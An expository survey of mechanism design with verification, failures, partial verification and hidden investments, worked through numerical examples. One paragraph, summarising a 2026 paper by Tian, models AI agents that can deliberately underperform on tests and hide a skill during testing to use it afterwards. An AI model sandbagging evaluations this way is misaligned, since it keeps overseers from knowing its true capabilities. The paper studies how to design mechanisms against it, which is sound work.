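Zhang and de Weerdt's *Creating incentives to prevent intentional execution failures* gives an example with two agents, here called Ana and Ben. Ana has a goal worth 10 to her, which takes two steps in a fixed order. She can do the first step at a cost of 8, and only Ben can do the second, at a cost of 1. The plan is worth 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, so the mechanism selects it. Ana gains 2 before payments if Ben takes part and nothing if he doesn't, so the pivot mechanism pays Ben 2. If he is paid in advance, he earns 1 by doing his step and 2 by refusing. If he refuses, Ana has spent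 8 on a useless first step and paid 1 to the mechanism.

The designer can instead wait, see which steps the agents complete, and put the actual outcome into the VCG formula. Ben still receives 2 if he works, a gain of 1 after his costs. If he refuses after Ana has done her step, the others' total is −8, so he owes 8. But if Ben refuses anyway, perhaps out of spite, Ana still loses the 8 she spent. Delayed VCG payments are therefore not what Zhang and de Weerdt call strongly individually rational, meaning that an honest agent never ends up with a loss, even when others don't deliver.

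### Paying for measured time

Nisan and Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, showed how much a designer can gain by measuring how long the work takes. Several owners each have a computer, and the designer wants a list of tasks finished as early as possible. An owner's type is the shortest time each task would take on their computer. The owner can run a task more slowly, and each unit of running time costs them 1.

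After the work, the designer pays each owner a compensation and a bonus. The compensation equals the time the owner's machine actually ran. The bonus is the negative of the whole job's finishing time, calculated from that owner's measured times and the other owners' reported times. Because the compensation cancels the owner's cost, the owner's net gain is the bonus, so every owner wants the job to finish early.

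In their example, the shortest times are:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's machine | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Ben's machine | 100 | 60 | 100 |

The best schedule gives Ana tasks 1 and 3, which take 55, and gives Ben task 2, which takes 60. The job finishes at 60, so Ana's bonus is −60. If she claims that task 3 would take her 200, she gets tasks 1 and 2, the job finishes at 100, and her bonus falls to −100. If she claims that task 2 would take her only 4, she gets all three tasks, which take her 85, and her bonus is −85. If she reports honestly but works slowly and finishes at 100, her bonus is −100.

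No owner would volunteer for a bonus of −60, so the designer adds to each owner's bonus the time the others would have needed to finish without that owner. Ben alone would need 260, so Ana's bonus becomes 260 − 60 = 200. Ana alone would need 85, so Ben's becomes 85 − 60 = 25. If that is too expensive, the designer can shrink all the bonuses. Owners only compare one bonus with another, so any increasing function of the bonus gives the same incentives.

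Reporting honestly and working at full speed is a dominant strategy here, because Ana's bonus depends on the times Ben reports and not on how fast he really works. Nisan and Ronen prove that if the work is not timed, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a finishing time below twice the shortest possible one.

The bonus keeps owners honest only if the designer finds the best schedule, which is NP-hard. If the designer uses a good but imperfect schedule, an owner can gain by claiming to be very slow at certain tasks, which steers the designer towards a better schedule. Timing doesn't expose this lie because the owner never runs those tasks. Nisan and Ronen restore honesty when the number of machines is fixed and the running times have known limits, using a polynomial-time method that comes as close to the best schedule as the designer wants.

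Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to a Task Delegation Problem*, use the same idea when the designer sees the order in which an agent did the tasks. Each agent's preferred order differs from the employer's by a private amount, and each unit of adjustment costs the agent 1. The agent who reports the smallest difference wins the work and receives the second-smallest report minus the difference that remains in the finished work. Suppose Ana's difference is 3 and Ben's is 5. If Ana adjusts until the difference is 1, she spends 2 and receives 4. If she adjusts nothing, she receives 2. She gains 2 either way, so she has no reason to lie, but also no reason to adjust. Their claim that the result is efficient therefore relies on agents settling ties in the employer's favour.

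### Work that may fail by accident

Often the designer sees only whether the work succeeded, and honest effort sometimes fails. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) model agents who each have a private cost and a private chance of success.

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | 210 × chance − cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0.5 | 75 |
| Second | 100 | 1 | 110 |
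| Third | 60 | 0.9 | 129 |

The third contractor should get the job. A VCG payment based on reports would credit the winner with 210 times their claimed chance of success, so every contractor would claim to be certain of succeeding. Porter and colleagues instead base the payment on whether the job succeeds. The winner receives 210 for success and nothing for failure, and in either case pays 110, the expected gain from the next-best contractor. The third contractor therefore receives 100 for success and pays 110 for failure, for an average profit of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 110 − 60 = 19.

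More generally, a winner with cost c and success chance p expects a profit of pV − c minus the best rival's figure, where V is the value of success. A contractor's report affects only whether they win, and they want to win exactly when their own figure is the highest, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. It also deters deliberate failure, since a contractor who took the job and did nothing would pay 110.

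An honest contractor who is unlucky loses 170, counting the cost of the work, so the scheme needs people who can afford such a loss and who care only about their average payoff. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings prove in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* that the approach works for general task allocation if and only if agents' valuations are risk-neutral.

The designer can also lose money when tasks are valuable only together. Suppose two tasks are worth 3 together and nothing separately, and two agents can each do a different one at no cost to themselves. Each agent then receives 3, so the designer pays 6 for a gain of 3. Porter and colleagues prove that no efficient, strategy-proof mechanism with voluntary participation always avoids such losses.

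### When one agent's work depends on another's

The difficulties grow when one task can start only after another has succeeded. In Porter and colleagues' example, delivering an object is worth 20. A direct route succeeds one time in ten. Another route has two legs, each of which succeeds half the time. Attempting the direct route or either leg costs 1. Ana runs the direct route and the first leg, and Ben runs the second leg. The two-leg route has the higher expected gain, 3.5 against 1. Ben receives 18 if the object arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't, so he gains 2.5 on average after costs.

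Now suppose Ana's leg never succeeds but she has claimed a chance of one half. If Ben is honest, he never gets to carry the object and pays 2 every time. He would do better to claim that his leg is hopeless, so that the designer picks the direct route and his average gain is zero. His honesty is a best reply only if Ana is honest. The mechanism is ex post incentive compatible but not strategy-proof, and Porter and colleagues prove that no efficient mechanism with voluntary participation can be strategy-proof in this kind of setting. They leave open how to handle deliberate failures among dependent tasks, where an agent can fail at one task to escape the cost of the next.

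Zhang and de Weerdt study that case and state that if agents may refuse to do their part, no efficient mechanism is truthful in dominant strategies, even if the designer detects every refusal. They omit the proof for lack of space. The theorem is too broad as stated, because the single-task mechanism above is efficient, strategy-proof and safe against refusal. Their proof uses tasks that agents must do in order, and a small example shows why the order matters.

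Suppose a client gains 10 from having a wall covered. Ben can paint it at a cost of b, but only after Ana has stripped it, which costs her nothing. He can also panel it without her at a cost of c. Only Ben knows b and c. The efficient choice is whichever method costs less.

Suppose Ana promises to strip the wall but never turns up. If the plan was to paint, Ben has nothing to do and receives an amount F. He receives an amount Q for panelling. As in any strategy-proof mechanism, neither amount can depend on his own report.

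When c = 2 and b is 1, honesty leads to the painting plan and gives Ben F, while claiming that b is 3 would give him Q − 2, so F must be at least Q − 2. When c = 2 and b is 3, honesty gives him Q − 2, while claiming that b is 1 would give him F, so F can be at most Q − 2. F must therefore equal Q − 2. But when c = 4 and b is 3 or 5, the same reasoning shows that F must equal Q − 4, and F cannot equal both Q − 2 and Q − 4.

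This argument doesn't depend on the budget or voluntary participation, and it holds even if the designer knows for certain that Ana was at fault. Her motive doesn't matter either, because a broken-down van would leave Ben in the same position. That is why the theorem for accidental failures is so similar.

The argument requires that honesty be optimal for Ben when Ana breaks her word, that his costs depend on what she does, and that the designer stick to the original plan. If Ben could switch to panelling as soon as Ana failed to appear, and earned Q for a finished wall however he covered it, he would get Q − c under either report and the contradiction would disappear. Switching avoids the contradiction only if it is quick and Ben has not already spent money preparing to paint.

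### Fines, refunds and full verification

Since dominance cannot be achieved, Zhang and de Weerdt aim for an ex post equilibrium that also protects honest agents from loss. Their mechanism uses delayed VCG payments if everyone delivers. If an agent fails to deliver, that agent pays at least the most that any type could have gained from what happened. The mechanism then reimburses everyone else for their reported loss, and may add a sum that their own report cannot affect.

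In the opening example, Ana gets her 8 back if Ben refuses. Ben gained nothing from the abandoned plan, so even a fine of zero would satisfy the rule, and a fine of 8 would pay for the refund. If Ana is honest, Ben can cheat either by causing a failure, which leaves him with no gain, or by lying without causing one, which is no better than honesty under the VCG payments. This argument requires honest agents to at least break even when all goes well. Zhang and de Weerdt allow any non-negative subtracted term in the VCG formula, including a large fixed fee that would violate this condition. The pivot version satisfies it.

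The refund shows why honesty is not a dominant strategy. If Ana knew that Ben would refuse, she could report a cost of 8.90 instead of 8. The plan would still look worth 0.10, so it would go ahead, and she would spend 8 and collect 8.90.

Another weakness of the fine is that it punishes even agents who fail by accident. Zhang and de Weerdt note that the designer cannot tell deliberate failures from accidental ones, and they leave open how to handle both while protecting everyone else from loss.

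They recover dominance under full verification, where the designer eventually learns every agent's true type. The designer can then fine each liar more than they could have gained, so honesty is best whatever the others do. They also suggest that checking all the planned actions is enough, but the wall example contradicts this. Suppose painting would cost Ben 1 and panelling 2, and he knows that Ana won't turn up. He can claim that painting would cost him 3, panel the wall, and gain 8. Panelling does cost him 2, so every planned action passes the check, and nobody measures his painting cost because he never paints. If the designer offered Ben more for a cancelled painting job, he would claim a low painting cost whenever he knew that Ana would be absent. Full verification therefore has to cover the cost of work that no one did, which a stopwatch can't measure.

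Porter and colleagues assume less, that the designer sees each agent's actual costs after the work. The designer repays those costs and adds a small share of the total gain, so every agent wants to maximize the total. With two agents and a share of 1% each, the designer keeps 98% of the expected gain. The mechanism is efficient and ex post incentive compatible even when tasks depend on one another. But a small share is a weak incentive. With a 1% share, an agent who gets a private benefit of 1 from a plan that is worse by 50 would lose only 0.50 of the bonus by steering the designer towards it.

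### Asking how things turned out

A designer who can't observe the results of a decision can ask the agents to report their payoffs from it. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, uses this to get around the impossibility of efficient design when one agent's information affects another's value. In his two-stage mechanism, agents report their types and the designer makes the decision. Agents then observe their own payoffs from the decision and report them, and payments are made last. Each agent receives the sum of the payoffs that the others report, less a term that the agent's own reports cannot affect.

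In the earlier plant example, suppose site A would bring the firm 5 more in profit than site B and cause the neighbour 8 more in damage. If the firm understates the damage and gets site A, the neighbour later reports the extra loss of 8 and the firm has to pay for it, which leaves the firm 3 worse off than at site B. If the extra damage were only 2, the firm would be 3 better off at site A and would report the truth.

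The neighbour's second report affects what the firm pays but not what the neighbour receives, so his payment gives him no reason either to lie or to be accurate. A neighbour with a grudge could falsely report a loss of 20 and still receive the same payment. Paying him according to his report would be worse, because he would profit from exaggerating.

The second stage also doesn't ensure that people want to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) shows in a simple trading example that Mezzetti's mechanism is efficient and truthful but never guarantees voluntary trade.

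### Taking a share of the result

Publishers pay authors royalties and governments tax profits, and both payments depend on what was actually earned. Deb and Mishra (2014), in *Implementation with Contingent Contracts*, study what a designer gains from such payments when honesty has to be a dominant strategy. In their simplest contract, which is linear, the agent keeps a positive share of their realised payoff and pays a fixed amount that may be zero or negative.

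In one of their examples, the designer wants to help whoever is worst off. Ben gets 4 from plan X and 2 from plan Y. Ana gets 3 from X and 5 from Y if she is the first type, and 1 from X and 2 from Y if she is the second. The designer should choose X for the first type, because the smaller payoff is 3 under X and 2 under Y. For the second type, the designer should choose Y, because the smaller payoff is 1 under X and 2 under Y. No fixed prices can make Ana report her type honestly. Her first type values Y over X by 2 and her second type by only 1, yet the rule gives Y to the second type, so it fails the pairwise check.

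A royalty solves the problem. Ana keeps everything if she reports the first type and half if she reports the second. The first type gets 3 by being honest and 2.5 (half of 5) by lying. The second type gets 1 either way, because honesty gives her half of 2, so she has no reason to lie. A fixed price costs both types the same, but a 50% royalty on plan Y costs the first type 2.5 and the second type only 1.

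Deb and Mishra identify exactly which rules such contracts can support. Say that type s outdoes type t if s would get at least as much from t's outcome as t does. Since the contract leaves an agent with more when the realised payoff is higher, s could claim to be t and end up with at least what t has, so an honest s must end up at least as well off as t. Along a chain in which each type outdoes the next, the first type must therefore end up at least as well off as the last. The rule fails if the chain loops back, with the last type getting strictly more from the first type's outcome than the first type does. A rule with no such loops is called acyclic. Deb and Mishra prove that when the number of types is finite, acyclicity is both necessary and sufficient, and a linear contract can implement any rule that a more complicated contingent contract can.

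Acyclicity is a weaker requirement than cyclic monotonicity. It permits rules that maximise any measure that never falls when someone's payoff rises, as long as the designer breaks ties consistently. One such measure is the payoff of the worst-off agent.

Linear contracts also remove the deficit of the VCG mechanism. With n agents, each agent keeps 1/n of their own payoff and receives 1/n of the payoffs the others report, so everyone gets an equal share of the total and the payments add up to zero. Agents may still refuse to join. If a seller values an object at 0.7 and a buyer values it at 0.8, each ends up with 0.4 after the trade, so the seller would rather keep the object.

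Deb and Mishra require what an agent keeps to rise strictly with their realised payoff, so that the designer cannot buy the agent out completely and make them indifferent between all reports. Jacques Crémer pointed out in 1987 that a designer who leaves the agent a tiny share can capture almost the whole gain. Deb and Mishra explain that designers seldom do so because they may lack the cash to buy such a large stake, and because an agent who has to make an unseen investment may take the cash and not invest.

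The results extend to payoffs that depend partly on luck, if for each outcome the designer can rank the types by how high their payoffs tend to be. They don't cover agents whose effort falls as their share shrinks.

### When some lies are impossible

In the mechanisms so far, the designer checks reports after the decision. Sometimes the designer knows from the start that certain people cannot tell certain lies, because a claim needs a document or a demonstration. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, modelled this by letting the messages available to an agent depend on the agent's true type. The revelation principle can then fail, so a designer who considers only truthful mechanisms may miss the best one.

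Suppose workers are novices, journeymen or masters, and each can pass for at most one grade above their own. An employer wants to give a bonus to journeymen and masters but not novices. If the employer rewards everyone who claims to be at least a journeyman, novices will claim to be journeymen and get the bonus. If the employer rewards only those who claim to be masters, journeymen will claim to be masters and get the bonus, but novices can't. The second rule gives every worker the right outcome, but no mechanism in which journeymen report honestly can do so.

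Green and Laffont characterised when the principle survives. Their nested range condition states that if type s can pass for type t, then s can also send every message that t can send. With M(s) for the messages available to s,

t ∈ M(s) implies M(t) ⊆ M(s)

The workers violate the condition, because a novice can pass for a journeyman and a journeyman can pass for a master, but a novice can't pass for a master. If the condition holds, the usual proof works, because s could have sent any message that t sent in the original mechanism.

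Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that the nested range condition may be too restrictive in economically interesting cases. They therefore study mechanisms that don't rely on honest reports and show that partial verification can enable efficient trade between a buyer and a seller that would otherwise be impossible. Payments complicate the nested range condition. In *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"*, Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) acknowledge that Lan Yu found a mistake in their version for quasi-linear utility.

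In other models, agents choose which evidence to hand over. A worker paid by output can show the employer fewer finished pieces than they have made, but not more. Kartik and Tercieux (2008), in *Implementation with Evidence*, study when a designer can ensure that *every* equilibrium gives the right outcome, if the agents all know the facts and the designer doesn't. Agents may be unable to produce false evidence, or may only prefer not to. They find that the designer can carry out any rule if there are at least three agents, one of them slightly dislikes lying, and no outcome is the favourite of all the agents or of all but one.

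Tests can also be unreliable. Ball and Kattwinkel's *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* lets the agent's type determine the chance of passing each test. As the tests improve, the best mechanism changes continuously from the one without verification to one in which the designer captures the whole gain.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026, revised in October) is a theoretical paper that applies partial verification to AI agents that work over many periods. It assumes that a capable system can underperform on a test but a weak one cannot fake an ability it lacks. Tian proves that honest and obedient mechanisms are still sufficient in this model, and derives a separate "verification rent". In ordinary screening, each type could imitate its neighbours on both sides, and the constraints that deter this fix how fast an agent's gain rises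 with its type. If only the more capable can imitate the less capable, half of those constraints disappear and the gain may rise faster. The designer can also limit which tools a system may use, and can make later permissions depend on earlier conduct. The mechanism still has to deter double deviations, in which a system hides a skill during testing and uses it afterwards.

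## Hidden investments made before reporting

Agents can often change their own types before a mechanism runs, as a telecom firm does when it develops new technology before a spectrum auction. The designer first announces the rules, and each agent then takes a hidden action and bears its cost. These actions affect which types the agents turn out to have, and the agents report their types afterward. The designer has to get honest reports and also give the agents good reasons to invest.

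### Investments that change only the investor's own type

Suppose Ana values the painting at 6, Ben values it at 8, and the seller uses a second-price auction. Ana can spend 2 on refitting a room for the painting, which would raise her value to 11. She would then win, pay 8 and gain 11 − 8 − 2 = 1. The refit raises the total value from 8 to 11 at a cost of 2, so society also gains 1. If the refit cost 4, Ana and society would each lose 1.

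Under a VCG mechanism, an honest agent's payoff is the total value minus hᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports. An investment that changes nobody else's type leaves hᵢ unchanged, so the agent's payoff before the investment cost rises by exactly as much as the total value. The agent therefore invests when this increase exceeds the cost, which is also when the investment is socially efficient.

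*Contractual Solutions to the Hold-Up Problem* (Rogerson, 1992) studies partners who invest in a relationship before they agree on what to do together. They often invest too little because they expect the others to capture part of the return in bargaining. The paper shows that suitable contracts can solve this problem under several assumptions about who knows what. If a mechanism is efficient and honest reporting is a best reply on average, efficient investment by everyone is an equilibrium.

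Learning about one's own value is also an investment. Suppose the painting is worth either 4 or 16 to Ana, with equal chance, and she can pay an appraiser to find out which. Without the appraisal, she bids her average value of 10, beats Ben's 8 and gains 2. With the appraisal, she wins only when the painting is worth 16, and gains ½ × (16 − 8) = 4 on average. The appraisal is therefore worth 2 to her. It is worth the same to society, because the average total value rises from 10 to ½ × 16 + ½ × 8 = 12. Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki proved in 2002 that VCG mechanisms give the right incentive to acquire information whenever values are private.

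### Why efficient investment requires strategy-proofness

Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2015) proved the converse in *Strategy-Proofness, Investment Efficiency, and Marginal Returns*, so a mechanism that always chooses the efficient outcome induces efficient investment if and only if it is strategy-proof.

To prove the "only if" part, fix the others' valuations. Let u(v) be what agent i gets from the mechanism with valuation v, before subtracting the cost of investing, and let W(v) be the highest total value. Suppose that moving from v to v′ raises u by 3 and W by 5. If the move costs 4, it is efficient, but the agent won't make it. If u instead rose by more than W, the agent would make a wasteful investment whenever the cost was between the two increases. Efficient investment at every possible cost therefore requires u and W to change by the same amount between any two valuations. The difference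 between u and W then cannot depend on the agent's own valuation, which is the definition of a VCG mechanism.

A first-price auction shows why the phrase "whatever the costs" matters. In the earlier example with values spread evenly from 0 to 20, each bidder bids half their value. Suppose Ana can raise her value from 10 to 12 at a cost of 1.5, and Ben's value is 8. The investment would raise total value by 2, more than it costs, but Ana would keep only half of the increase. She would gain 1 and spend 1.5, so she doesn't invest.

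But Ana does not know Ben's value when she invests. In the first-price auction, a bidder with value v wins with probability v/20 and keeps v/2 when she wins, for an average gain of v²/40. The second-price auction gives the same average gain, and the average total value is 10 + v²/40. Under either auction, raising v from 10 to 12 is worth an average of 1.1 both to Ana and to society. The first-price auction gives the right incentive only because these averages happen to match in this symmetrical case. If Ben saw Ana invest, he would bid differently and they would no longer match. Leandro Arozamena and Estelle Cantillon found in 2004 that second-price procurement auctions induce efficient investment and first-price ones do not.

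Few real mechanisms are exactly efficient and strategy-proof, so Hatfield and colleagues also proved an approximate version. The further a mechanism is from strategy-proof or efficient, the further agents' investments can be from efficient. For example, if an agent's private gain from any change of valuation differs from the social gain by at most 0.5, the agent's favourite investment is at most 0.5 worse for society than the best one.

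They applied the result to large markets. In a uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the same price per unit, one bidder among thousands can hardly move the price, so truthful bidding is nearly optimal and investment is nearly efficient. Hatfield, Kojima and Kominers (2014), in *Investment Incentives in Labor Market Matching*, similarly found that workers acquire nearly the efficient amount of skill before being matched with firms if the matching system sets salaries in small steps and picks the stable match that workers like best.

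### Ruling out the bad equilibria

These results show that efficient investment is an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. *Implementation of Efficient Investments in Mechanism Design* (Tomoeda, 2016) gives an example with two telecom firms and one spectrum licence. Each firm chooses its value *a* for the licence, and a higher *a* costs more.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching value a | a²/6 | a²/4 |
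| Best value to choose if sure to win | 3 | 2 |
| Profit from a free licence | 1.5 | 1 |

Firm A should invest and get the licence. This happens in an equilibrium of an ascending auction, where A raises its value to 3, B does nothing, and A wins for free.

But suppose firm B has already raised its value to 2. Firm A would have to pay 2 to win, and the licence can bring it at most 1.5 after the cost of investing. A therefore stays out, B wins for free, and the profit is 1 instead of 1.5. B's spending is sunk by the time of the auction, so it works as a commitment to bid high. The bad equilibrium survives even if bidders occasionally make mistakes. Tomoeda proves that no efficient mechanism can rule out such equilibria if all investment happens beforehand.

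The problem can disappear if firms can also invest after the auction. A firm that has not yet invested then values the licence at the profit it could make by investing later, which is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. B would have to pay 1.5 to win, so investing early can only lose it money. A wins and invests afterwards.

Tomoeda (2018), in *Efficient Investments in the Implementation Problem*, shows that this requires exactly that the mechanism be commitment-proof. Before the mechanism runs, an agent could pay money to a friend, who returns it only if the agent's favourite outcome is chosen. The agent would then act as though that outcome were worth more. A mechanism is commitment-proof if nobody can gain from such a deal. If the government gave the licence away to the firm with the higher value, B could pay a friend 1, to be returned on winning. This would raise B's value to 2, above A's 1.5, so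 B would win and make a profit of 1. If the winner had to pay the loser's value, B would lose 0.5 by making the same deal.

Tomoeda assumes that the agents know one another's costs but the designer doesn't, that investments can't be undone, and that waiting to invest is slightly cheaper. The designer can then make every equilibrium efficient if and only if the rule is commitment-proof. This condition is weaker than strategy-proofness, and some efficient rules meet it with payments that add up to zero. The result does not contradict the converse proved by Hatfield and colleagues, because they consider only investments made beforehand. If firms can also invest after the auction, a firm's value at the auction already reflects its costs, but otherwise that value reveals nothing about what it cost to reach.

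### When the designer can only approximate the best outcome

Many allocation problems are too hard to solve exactly, so designers use fast algorithms that come close. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design with Investment* (Akbarpour, Kominers and colleagues, 2023) shows that these algorithms can be nearly efficient and still fail completely to induce nearly efficient investment.

In their example, three bidders want to ship one item each in a container of size 1.

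| Bidder | Value of shipping | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the most valuable item accounts for at least 99% of the total value of all the items, the algorithm ships it alone. Otherwise it finds the best combination. It therefore never loses more than 1% of the achievable value. Each shipper pays the lowest value they could have reported and still had their item shipped, so reporting truthfully is optimal.

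The algorithm ships A and B, and A pays nothing. If A can spend 200 to raise its value to 200.02, it will, because it still pays nothing and its gain rises from 0.01 to 0.02. But A's item then exceeds the 99% threshold, so the algorithm ships it alone. The total value after subtracting the 200 is 0.02, whereas shipping both items would have given 1.02. Making A's starting value smaller brings the ratio of these totals as close to zero as one likes.

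The approximate result of Hatfield and colleagues still holds here because it measures the loss in absolute terms. Leaving B's item behind loses 1 out of 201.02, about half a percent. But 200 of that total repays A's investment, so the loss is almost all of the remaining 1.02.

The algorithm has to change, not just the prices, because Akbarpour and colleagues prove that all truthful payments for the same algorithm create the same incentives to invest. In the example, A raised its value for an outcome it was already getting, and this hurt B without raising A's payment. If an algorithm never allows this kind of uncompensated harm, its worst-case performance is as good with investment as without. Greedy algorithms, which rank bids by a score and accept them one at a time without reversing any decision, have this property. So did the algorithm behind the 2016 US auction of broadcast spectrum,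 provided that it could always tell which stations fitted together. Akbarpour and colleagues also repaired a fast method for the container problem that came as close as desired to the best packing but guaranteed nothing once a bidder could invest.

Their guarantee covers a single investor and deterministic algorithms, and it can fail for randomized ones. For example, an algorithm that ships the best combination half the time and nothing otherwise achieves half the possible value on average, whatever the bidders' values are. But if a lone bidder could raise its value from 0 to 3 at a cost of 2, it would expect to gain only 1.5 from shipping, so it would not invest, and society would lose the entire possible net gain of 1.

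### Investments that change other people's types

All the positive results about VCG mechanisms so far depend on each investment changing only the investor's type. *Mechanism Design in Hidden Action and Hidden Information* (Matsushima and Noda, 2016) describes an established firm that obstructs a new rival before a procurement auction and so avoids competing on price.

Suppose Ana values the painting at 10 and Ben values it at 8, and Ana can spend 1 to damage Ben's prospects so that the painting is worth only 4 to him. Ana wins either way, so the spending adds nothing to the value of the outcome and wastes 1.

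| | Ana does nothing | Ana sabotages Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's value | 8 | 4 |
| Total value minus Ana's spending | 10 | 9 |
| Ana's payoff, second-price auction | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
| Ana's payoff, pure-VCG, before the fixed fee | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

The second-price auction rewards the sabotage with an extra 3. It is the pivot version of VCG, so Ana pays the loss her presence causes Ben, and weakening him reduces that loss.

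The same auction discourages investments that help a rival. If Ana could spend 1 on research that raised her value to 12 and Ben's to 10, the total value would rise by 2. Her value would still exceed his by only 2, so after paying for the research, her payoff would fall from 2 to 1. Under pure-VCG, her payoff would rise from 10 to 11.

Under pure-VCG, Ana pays the fixed fee whoever wins, and when Ben wins she receives a payment equal to the value he places on the painting. Her payoff before the fee is therefore the painting's value to whoever gets it, and she can increase her payoff only by increasing that value.

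Matsushima and Noda show how to run this as a live auction. Everyone pays the fee at the start. The price starts very high and falls until somebody claims the painting. That person pays nothing more, and everyone else receives the final price as compensation. Ana's best strategy is to claim the painting when the price reaches 10. If she claimed it at 12, she would miss the chance to receive more than 10 if someone else claimed it first. If she waited until 9, someone might claim it at 9.5 and leave her with 9.5 instead of a painting worth 10.

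### Each way of deviating narrows the choice of payments

The second-price auction fails against one kind of hidden action. In *Mechanism Design with General Ex-Ante Investments*, Matsushima and Noda (2020) prove a general result about how fast the set of workable payment rules shrinks as agents gain more possible actions.

The model has a finite number m of possible states, each consisting of everyone's types and any public information. A payment rule for one agent is a list of m numbers, one for each state, so the designer starts with m dimensions of choice. The agent's hidden action affects only the probabilities of the states.

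Suppose the designer wants a particular level of research, and the agent can secretly do slightly more or slightly less. Let t(s) be the rate at which the probability of state s changes as research increases, v(s) the agent's value of the outcome in that state, x(s) the payment and c′ the marginal cost of research. The agent will choose the intended level only if a small change brings no gain:

Σ t(s)[v(s) − x(s)] − c′ = 0

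If the designer adds an extra charge z(s), the new payment rule must also satisfy

Σ t(s)[v(s) − x(s) − z(s)] − c′ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives

Σ t(s) z(s) = 0

A small change in the hidden action must not change the average extra charge. This is a single linear equation in the m numbers z(s), so it removes one dimension from the set of possible charges. Each additional kind of action that shifts the probabilities in a new direction adds another equation. If an agent has K independent ways of deviating, the set has at most m − K dimensions.

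For example, suppose there are three states. If Ana can shift probability between the first and second, any extra charge must be the same in both, because she would otherwise shift probability towards the state with the lower charge. If she can also shift probability between the second and third, the charge must be the same in all three. Being able to shift directly between the first and third adds no restriction, since she can already do that in two steps.

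The argument requires the agent to be able to move a little in both directions from the intended action. If the designer wants no sabotage at all, Ana can deviate only upwards, and the condition is just that she must not gain from sabotage. m − K is an upper limit because the equations cover only small deviations, and an agent may also have large ones, such as abandoning the research entirely. Matsushima and Noda show that the limit is exact if there are intermediate actions, with intermediate probabilities and costs, between the intended action and every alternative.

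The result explains why a payment rule that works well can fail when agents discover a new action. The new action adds an equation that the old payments may not satisfy.

It also explains the sabotage example. The pivot payment differs from a pure-VCG payment by the total value that the others could have had without the agent. The pivot mechanism can therefore induce efficient actions only if small changes in an agent's action leave the average of that total unchanged. If the action affects other people's types, this happens only by coincidence, and one such action is enough to break the mechanism. Daniel Krähmer and Roland Strausz found this in 2007 for investments measured by one number.

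### Why only pure-VCG survives

The probabilities of m states must add up to 1, so they can change in at most m − 1 independent directions. Matsushima and Noda call the actions rich if an agent can shift the probabilities in all of these directions. This leaves only one dimension in which payment rules can vary, so any two workable rules differ by a constant fee.

Pure-VCG mechanisms always work. Each agent receives the total value, less a fixed fee and their own costs, so an agent who alone changes action gains exactly what society gains. If the actions are already efficient, no such change helps. When agents have a rich set of actions, only pure-VCG mechanisms work, because any mechanism that works can differ from pure-VCG only by a constant, which can be included in the fixed fee.

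Pure-VCG extends the idea of selling a project to an agent for a fixed price by selling society's entire gain to each agent at once.

If values are private, honesty is also a dominant strategy. Agents can't gain from a double deviation, since honesty remains best for whatever type their hidden action produces. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are possible, what they cost or how they affect the probabilities.

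With interdependent values, however, agents have a reason to lie under pure-VCG. Suppose, as before, that the painting is worth each person's own estimate plus half of the other's. Ana's estimate is 6 and Ben's is 8, so the painting is worth 10 to her and 11 to him. If she is honest, Ben wins and she receives 11. If she claims an estimate of 7.90, Ben still wins, but the designer calculates his value as 11.95 and pays her that amount.

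With private values, many payment rules induce honest reports, so a designer can look for one that also induces good actions. But when actions are rich, the payments that induce efficient actions are fixed up to a constant. If those payments encourage lying, no others will induce both honesty and efficient actions. Full efficiency is therefore usually impossible when actions are rich and values are interdependent, unless the designer can make payments depend on how well the outcome turned out, as in Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism.

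Even a single, ordinary investment can cause problems under interdependent values. In the earlier example, an appraisal shows Ana whether her own estimate should be 4 or 16. If Ben's estimate is 8, Ana should win when her estimate is above 8, and the truthful price is again 12.

| | Ana's value | Ben's value | Winner | Ana's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appraisal (estimate 10) | 14 | 13 | Ana | 2 |
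| Appraisal shows 16 | 20 | 16 | Ana | 8 |
| Appraisal shows 4 | 8 | 10 | Ben | 0 |

The appraisal raises Ana's average gain from 2 to 4, but the average total value only from 14 to 15. If it costs 1.5, she buys it and society loses 0.5. The price that keeps her report honest can therefore lead her to buy too much information. Bergemann and Välimäki showed that this conflict arises when agents acquire information, and Matsushima and Noda extended the result to all kinds of hidden actions.

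### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Hatfield and colleagues proved that every efficient, strategy-proof mechanism induces efficient investment. The second-price auction is efficient and strategy-proof, yet a bidder can gain by sabotaging a rival to lower the rival's value for the item. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that an agent's investment changes only that agent's own type.

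Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, have 10 possible types each, which gives 100 states. If Ana's actions can affect only the probabilities of her own types, they can shift the state probabilities in at most 9 independent directions, so at least 91 of the 100 dimensions of payment rules can remain. If her actions can also affect Ben's types in every possible way, they can shift the probabilities in 99 independent directions, and only one dimension remains.

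In the first case, Ana's actions do not affect a charge that depends only on Ben's type, so the charge does not change her incentives. The pivot payment differs from the pure-VCG payment only by such a charge. Matsushima and Noda show that, to induce efficient actions, an agent's expected payment given their own type need only equal the expected VCG payment plus a constant. If the agent can shift the probabilities of their own types in every direction, no other payments induce efficient actions.

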